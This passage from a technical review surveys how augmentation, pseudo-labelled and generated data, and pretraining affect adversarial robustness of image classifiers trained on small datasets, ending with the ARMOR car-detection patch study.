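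These classifiers are derived from the exact distributions, so the extra error does not come from having too few examples. Augmenting every class equally leaves $r$ unchanged and cannot remove the error, whereas the balanced softmax addresses it directly. Results on long-tailed datasets are therefore an imperfect guide to small balanced datasets, where the only problem is too few images.

More recent long-tailed methods focus on rebalancing. *TAET* (2025) trains in two stages and emphasizes rare classes more, *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adapts the strength of the attack, and *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) adjusts the margins between classes that the network tends to confuse. Their figures for the "tail" are not always comparable with earlier ones, because the two 2026 papers average over the 80% of classes with the fewest images. On CIFAR-10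 with an imbalance ratio of 50, that includes a class with about 2,100 images, while Cho and colleagues count only the smallest class, which has 100.

### Hyperspectral images

The largest reported gains come from hyperspectral images, where labelled data are often scarce. Zhang and colleagues added their version of RandAugment to the adversarial training of six networks on four datasets. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose in all 24 cases, by 2.5 to 36.6 points, with a median of about 10.

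Gains this large should be checked with a stronger attack. One network's PGD accuracy rose from 73.98% to 97.40%, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy, which would mean the attack hardly ever succeeded. The comparison of the six networks uses PGD and one other gradient-based attack, but not AutoAttack. In a separate test on one of the datasets, a ResNet-18 without RandAugment had an accuracy of 34.20% under PGD and 27.52% under AutoAttack, so PGD can overestimate robustness on these images too.

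Zhang and colleagues recommend RandAugment for small training sets and for classes with very similar spectra. They did not vary training set size, so the recommendation is a plausible guess. Their results agree with the long-tailed experiments that variety helps. Single operations rarely helped, and robustness rose steadily as they enlarged the list of operations from two to eleven.

### How strong should the policy be?

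Cubuk and colleagues measured how the best augmentation strength for ordinary training depends on dataset size. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 subsets of eight sizes, applied one RandAugment operation to each image at strengths between 0 and 30, and averaged the results over 20 random starts. The smaller sets gained more from augmentation but did best at lower strengths. This is surprising because small datasets normally need stronger measures against overfitting.

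A suggested explanation is that small training sets provide too little signal. A network can learn to ignore a distortion only if it has seen enough examples to identify what the distortion leaves unchanged. A set of 10,000 images contains many other frogs that show what a badly distorted frog should look like, while a set of 1,000 may contain none in a similar pose.

Cubuk and colleagues used the result to criticise searches that tune a policy on a small subset and then apply it to the full dataset, where it will be too weak. The same argument favours such policies when the training set is small. AutoAugment's search on CIFAR-10 used only 4,000 images, so its strengths may suit a small training set better than those of a policy tuned on all 50,000. However, the search used a small network and ordinary rather than adversarial training, and the best strength also depends on network size and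 the type of training.

The pattern is less clear on SVHN. With a WRN-28-10, RandAugment raised clean accuracy from 96.9% to 98.3% on the 73,257-image core set and from 98.5% to 99.0% on the full set of more than 600,000, so the smaller set again gained more. But the best augmentation strength was 9 on the core set and 7 on the full set, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 trend. The researchers tried only four strengths and changed other training settings between the two sets. Even the core set is larger than CIFAR-10, and the shortage of signal may matter only with a few thousand images.

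No comparable curve exists for adversarial training. The nearest evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who tried RandAugment strengths up to 19 on a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with 14,000 images and found the highest robust accuracy at 8. In principle, the best strength could move either way as the data shrink. A network with fewer images to fit has more spare capacity for hard ones, which allows a stronger policy. But an attack makes every distorted image even harder, which worsens the shortage of signal and favors a weaker policy.

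*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a reason to begin with a weaker augmentation policy. It describes adversarial training on small CIFAR-10 subsets that were half hard examples. In one experiment with 20,000 images, robust test accuracy fell when the hard images were included and rose when training used only the other 10,000. A strong policy can turn easy images into hard ones, and a small dataset has fewer easy images left to offset the damage.

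## Unlabelled, generated and pretraining data as alternatives

Extra images usually raise robust accuracy by more than augmentation does. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10. CutMix added 3.1 points, a million generated images added 6.3, and 500,000 unlabelled photographs added 8.6. But each remedy has requirements that a project with few images may not be able to meet:

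| Remedy | What it needs besides the labelled images |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | Computation for tuning |
| Unlabelled images | A large pool of similar images, and an ordinary classifier accurate enough to label them |
| Generated images | Enough images to train a generator, and the same kind of classifier |
| Pretraining | A network already trained on related images |

### Pseudo-labelling

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use unlabelled images in three steps:

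1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Let it label the unlabelled images. These guesses are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because nobody has attacked the images it labels. Ordinary training is enough to make it accurate, and on CIFAR-10 it labelled 96.0% of test images correctly.

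CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so Carmon and colleagues looked there for extra photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else, then removed near-copies of the test images. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 remaining photographs that the classifier was most confident about. The resulting set was far from clean, and many of the photographs selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

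Compared with early-stopped TRADES, the extra photographs nevertheless raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under a tuned PGD attack from 54.1% to 62.5% and its clean accuracy from 84.5% to 89.7%. Robust overfitting disappeared. Ordinary training on the same photographs gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

In an experiment on SVHN, pseudo-labels for additional training images worked almost as well as true labels. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% when training on the 73,000 core images alone. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels for those images instead raised it to 86.4%.

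### Why wrong labels do limited harm

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a classifier averages $\tilde n$ pseudo-labelled images, and a share $p$ of the labels is wrong. A wrong label reverses the sign of an image's contribution and cancels one correct image, so the average is approximately

$$\hat w \approx (1-2p)\,\theta^\star + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2/\tilde n .$$

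If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the noise, $\tilde n$ pseudo-labelled images with a fraction $p$ of wrong labels are about as useful as $(1-2p)^2\,\tilde n$ correctly labelled ones. This is 85% of $\tilde n$ when 4% of the labels are wrong and 36% when 20% are wrong. Even in the second case, collecting more images can make up for the loss.

Carmon and colleagues proved a rigorous version, which requires only about 58% of the pseudo-labels to be correct. The number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is then enough for robust accuracy too, and only the number of unlabelled images has to grow with the dimension. The guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled images as the corresponding guarantee requires labelled ones, although constants in such proofs usually overstate how many are needed.

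Irrelevant images do more harm in this model. If half of the pool is irrelevant to the task, the classifier needs twice as many relevant images, and so a pool four times as large. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a pool that was half irrelevant still improved robustness noticeably.

### Few labels and few images

Unlabelled images can help a great deal when labels are scarce. Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated the other 42,000 as unlabelled, alongside the 500,000 extra photographs. The resulting network was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images without the extra photographs. This somewhat overstates what 8,000 labels can achieve, because the classifier that selected the extra photographs had learned from all 50,000.

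The same experiments help estimate how many extra images would give the same gain as an augmentation. Adding 500,000 photographs multiplied the training set by 11, or about 3.5 doublings, and raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points. Adding 100,000 gave roughly half that gain for 1.6 doublings. Both gains are about 2.5 points per doubling. The earlier estimate for DAJAT used the rate for certified accuracy, which is twice as high.

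At this lower rate, DAJAT's average gain of 1.3 points equals the gain from adding about 40% more images instead of 20%, and CutMix's 3.1 points exceed the gain from doubling the dataset. Genuine CIFAR-10 images would probably add more per doubling than these loosely matched photographs, so each augmentation would be equivalent to fewer added images.

Carmon and colleagues also tried Cutout and AutoAugment on the labelled images alone, and neither improved robustness appreciably with their training settings.

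### CutMix on top of extra images

Extra images reduce the benefit of augmentation, especially for smaller networks. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks with weight averaging and measured these robust accuracies under AA+MT:

| Extra images | WRN-28-10, padded crop | WRN-28-10, CutMix | WRN-70-16, padded crop | WRN-70-16, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44 | 57.50 | 57.17 | 60.07 |
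| 1 million generated | 60.73 | 60.73 | 63.58 | 64.20 |
| 500,000 photographs | 63.05 | 62.06 | 65.88 | 66.56 |

Without extra images, CutMix adds about three points to either network. On the WRN-28-10, this gain disappears with generated images and turns into a one-point loss with photographs. The WRN-70-16 still gains 0.6 or 0.7 points.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller network's limited capacity. A network learns more from a new photograph than from a patched copy of an old one, and the smaller network cannot make full use of both. Fitting the patched copies reduces what it learns from the new photographs.

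CutMix probably also has less to improve because the photographs have already removed the overfitting, as AWP did in the AutoAugment experiments. The network has enough capacity to classify ordinary images, since CutMix raised clean accuracy in all six comparisons.

The small differences in the table are uncertain. Over ten runs without extra images, the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points with the padded crop and 0.2 with CutMix. If runs with photographs vary as much, the one-point loss is probably real, but the 0.7-point gain on the larger network could be due to chance.

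### Images from a generator trained on the same data

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive content. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the outside photographs with images from a generative model trained only on the original training set. An ordinary classifier labels the generated images, and adversarial training then mixes them with the originals in every batch.

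It is not obvious why generated images should help. In the Gaussian model, a generator would estimate the class mean by averaging the training images, then draw new images around that estimate. Averaging the new images would only recover the same estimate, so even a million of them would add no information about the true mean. Unlabelled photographs can add information because each one is a new sample from the real distribution.

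A generator for photographs can help because its design builds in assumptions about how images vary, much as flipping images builds in an assumption about symmetry. A million different images are also much harder to memorise than 50,000.

Even a crude generator improved robust accuracy slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and drew 100,000 extremely blurry images per class. The robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 0.93 points when these images made up a fifth of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half.

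Better generators produced much larger gains. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three: VDVAE, a variational autoencoder; BigGAN, a generative adversarial network; and DDPM, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. For 10,000 images from each source, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other images from that source:

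| Source | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source | Robust gain, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% | +0.9 |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% | +3.1 |
| VDVAE | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% | +1.1 |
| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% | +1.6 |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% | +6.3 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% | +8.6 |

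Augmented images stay close to the images they came from. DDPM's images are close to a test image almost as often as to a training image, so the model evidently did not just copy its training set. VDVAE and BigGAN also do not copy their training sets, but most of their images resemble one another. These similarities do not fully predict how much the images help, since CutMix images stay close to the training images but helped more than those from VDVAE or BigGAN.

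Gowal and colleagues also worked out when generated images would be as good as real ones. For a network of limited capacity, they are as good if the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image and the generated images have the same distribution as real ones. With unlimited capacity and computation, the generator needs only some chance of producing each realistic image, as long as it never produces one that the classifier mislabels. This fits the experiment with blurred images, which can help but take up capacity that the network could use for the originals.

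Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, nine points above the previous best without outside data. Training it took about 100 million generated images, according to Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. They say the leading methods of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard use either 500,000 outside photographs or millions of generated images. The best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard has since reached 75.28%.

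### Augmentation and extra images on similar networks

At first sight, good augmentation comes close to matching extra data. These results are for wide networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. PORT is a 2022 method that trains on generated images:

| Method | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 85.90 | 53.42 |
| IDBH | none | 88.61 | 55.83 |
| IDBH with AWP and weight averaging | none | 89.00 | 58.16 |
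| Carmon and colleagues' self-training | 0.5 million photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| PORT | 10 million generated | 87.00 | 60.60 |

The best augmentation-only result is 1.4 points below self-training and 2.4 below PORT, and it uses a smaller batch and therefore less computation per update. But it also uses AWP and weight averaging, while Carmon and colleagues' 2019 self-training recipe uses neither. Judging by its clean accuracy, their network was probably a WRN-28-10, while the others in the table are listed as WRN-34-10.

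The gap is larger when both approaches use more recent training methods. With weight averaging and a longer schedule, a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra photographs reached 63.05%, about five points above IDBH's best result on the deeper network. Augmentation has closed most of the gap to the 2019 extra-data results, but only part of the gap to the results now possible with the same data.

### When the generator has few images too

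The CIFAR-10 generators in both 2021 studies learned from all 50,000 training images. Their results therefore do not show that a generator trained on 5,000 images would help, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

The crude Gaussian generator fits a distribution to the images in each class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each class has 5,000 images, enough for the distribution to vary in every direction. With 500 images per class, it can vary in at most 499 directions, and every image it generates is a weighted combination of the training images, so the generator resembles a more elaborate MixUp.

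Neural generators also need a lot of data. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a requirement of about 10,000 images, even when the generator starts from a pretrained model. This figure comes from a 2020 paper on generative adversarial networks, so it may not hold for current diffusion models.

The pseudo-labels would also get worse. Cubuk and colleagues' large network, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, misclassified 14.1% of test images even with AutoAugment. By the rough two-class formula above, that error rate would waste nearly half of the generated images.

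CIFAR-100 may already show the problem. Gowal and colleagues reached 33.49% robust accuracy there with generated images, only about one point more than the 32.43% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with CutMix and weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, the lead over CutMix was six points. The lead could be smaller on CIFAR-100 because each class has only 500 training images, or because an ordinary classifier mislabels far more of its images.

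A generator trained on a large outside collection avoids the shortage of images, but it brings in outside data and may not suit the task. A nearest-neighbour test is a useful check on a generator trained on the small dataset itself. The test takes equal numbers of training images and held-out images and counts how often the generated images are closer to each group. If they are nearly always closer to the training images, the generator is mostly copying, and ordinary augmentation is a simpler way to get similar variety.

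### How much extra data is enough?

Training on a well-chosen tenth of the extra images can work nearly as well as training on all of them. Ghosh and colleagues argue that images near a network's decision boundary improve its robustness the most. They group the extra images by the network's internal features, use the groups to find where its predictions are least certain, and select mainly from there. They also keep some easier images so that the network does not overfit to the boundary.

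Ghosh and colleagues' best selection method reached nearly the same robust accuracy with between a fifth and a tenth of the extra images. On SVHN, a tenth of the generated images was enough, and total running time fell to about a quarter. Selection still requires collecting or generating the whole pool first, so they also adapted a diffusion model to produce images near the decision boundary directly.

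Selecting difficult images is riskier when the labelled set is small. In the 2026 experiments on hard examples described earlier, removing the hard half of a 20,000-image set improved robust accuracy. A small network with few training images may need to train on the easier images in a pool first.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence on data quality, from 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to its robustness but did not match it.

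These attacks were visible changes, such as overlaid patterns, altered colours and corruptions, made without access to the model. The figures are therefore weak evidence about robust accuracy at 8/255. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effects of model size and data quantity are hard to separate.

On robustness to small pixel changes, Zimmerli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wide networks were trained on large generated versions of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy grew with network size and the amount of data, but higher-quality images made training more efficient and poor ones limited the benefit of adding more data. In the study's projections, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

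### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining can supply general features such as edges and textures, so the network needs the small dataset only to learn what is specific to the task. The simplest version is robust fine-tuning, which continues adversarial training on the new images. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues started from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached 54.92% under AutoAttack, 1.5 points above PGD training from scratch in the table above and about a point below IDBH.

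Pretraining adds relatively little on the full CIFAR-10, but it should help more on a small dataset. On Imagenette, Li and colleagues' pretrained Vision Transformer had 66.47% robust accuracy with baseline augmentation. Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained from scratch, had 56.96% without DAJAT and 62.31% with it. Pretraining appears to help more than strong augmentation here, but the networks differ, and Imagenette is drawn from the dataset used for pretraining.

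Another approach leaves the pretrained network unchanged. CLIP, which learned from about 400 million images with captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),\,t_c)/T\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(z(x),\,t_j)/T\big)}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the encoded image, $t_c$ is the encoded phrase for class $c$, $\cos$ measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and $T$ is a constant. Adversarial prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors and adjusts only those vectors to lower the loss on attacked images. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, for example, it would learn about 8,000 values, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Having so few values to learn makes the method attractive for few-shot learning, where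 each class has only a few images.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that prompt tuning overfits differently from ordinary adversarial training. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the robust test loss stayed stable for classes seen in training but rose steadily for new classes that CLIP could otherwise recognise by name. Their remedy, ADAPT, trains decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts that work only on the seen classes, and pushes the real prompt away from them.

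For someone whose classes are fixed, the stable loss on seen classes is the more useful finding, since it suggests that early stopping matters less. The method's learned vectors change only the class descriptions, so they cannot stop an attack from moving the encoded image. Adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder can address that, but it takes far more computation.

### ARMOR: object detection with 780 training images

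ARMOR is a rare robustness test whose training set is small for practical reasons. The task is to find cars in video from a fixed overhead camera, with 780 labelled images for training and 63 for testing. The attacker prints a patterned patch and puts it on a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. Unlike small pixel changes, the patch is plainly visible and can have any printable colours, but it covers only a small area and has to work in every image.

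Wang and colleagues start from a detector already trained on other aerial images of cars. They fine-tune it on the new images, then on copies with everything outside the labelled boxes painted black, and finally on a mixture of both. In the last two stages, they also put a patch of random noise on every car. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection:

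| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| The same with black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ARMOR, all three stages | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Simulated weather, the most conventional of the augmentations, gave little protection against a patch made specifically for the detector. Black backgrounds helped most, but used alone they made the detector report objects wherever the image was not black, a problem the final stage corrected. With real printed patches, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning.

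The strongest of several attacks on ARMOR still lowered its average confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. With motion blur and no patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. The test images also come from the same video as the training images, although a second experiment with 541 drone images gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable on this task and gave bad results in every setting, but they do not publish the figures. Random patches were a workable substitute because the attacker controls only a small area. Random noise gives much weaker protection against changes to every pixel. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with such noise and had it vote over thousands of noisy copies of each test image. Its guaranteed accuracy was 63.8%, but only for perturbations of up to 2/255.

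Wang and colleagues note that aerial footage is plentiful and only the labels are scarce. Pseudo-labelling is designed for that situation, but they did not compare ARMOR with it.
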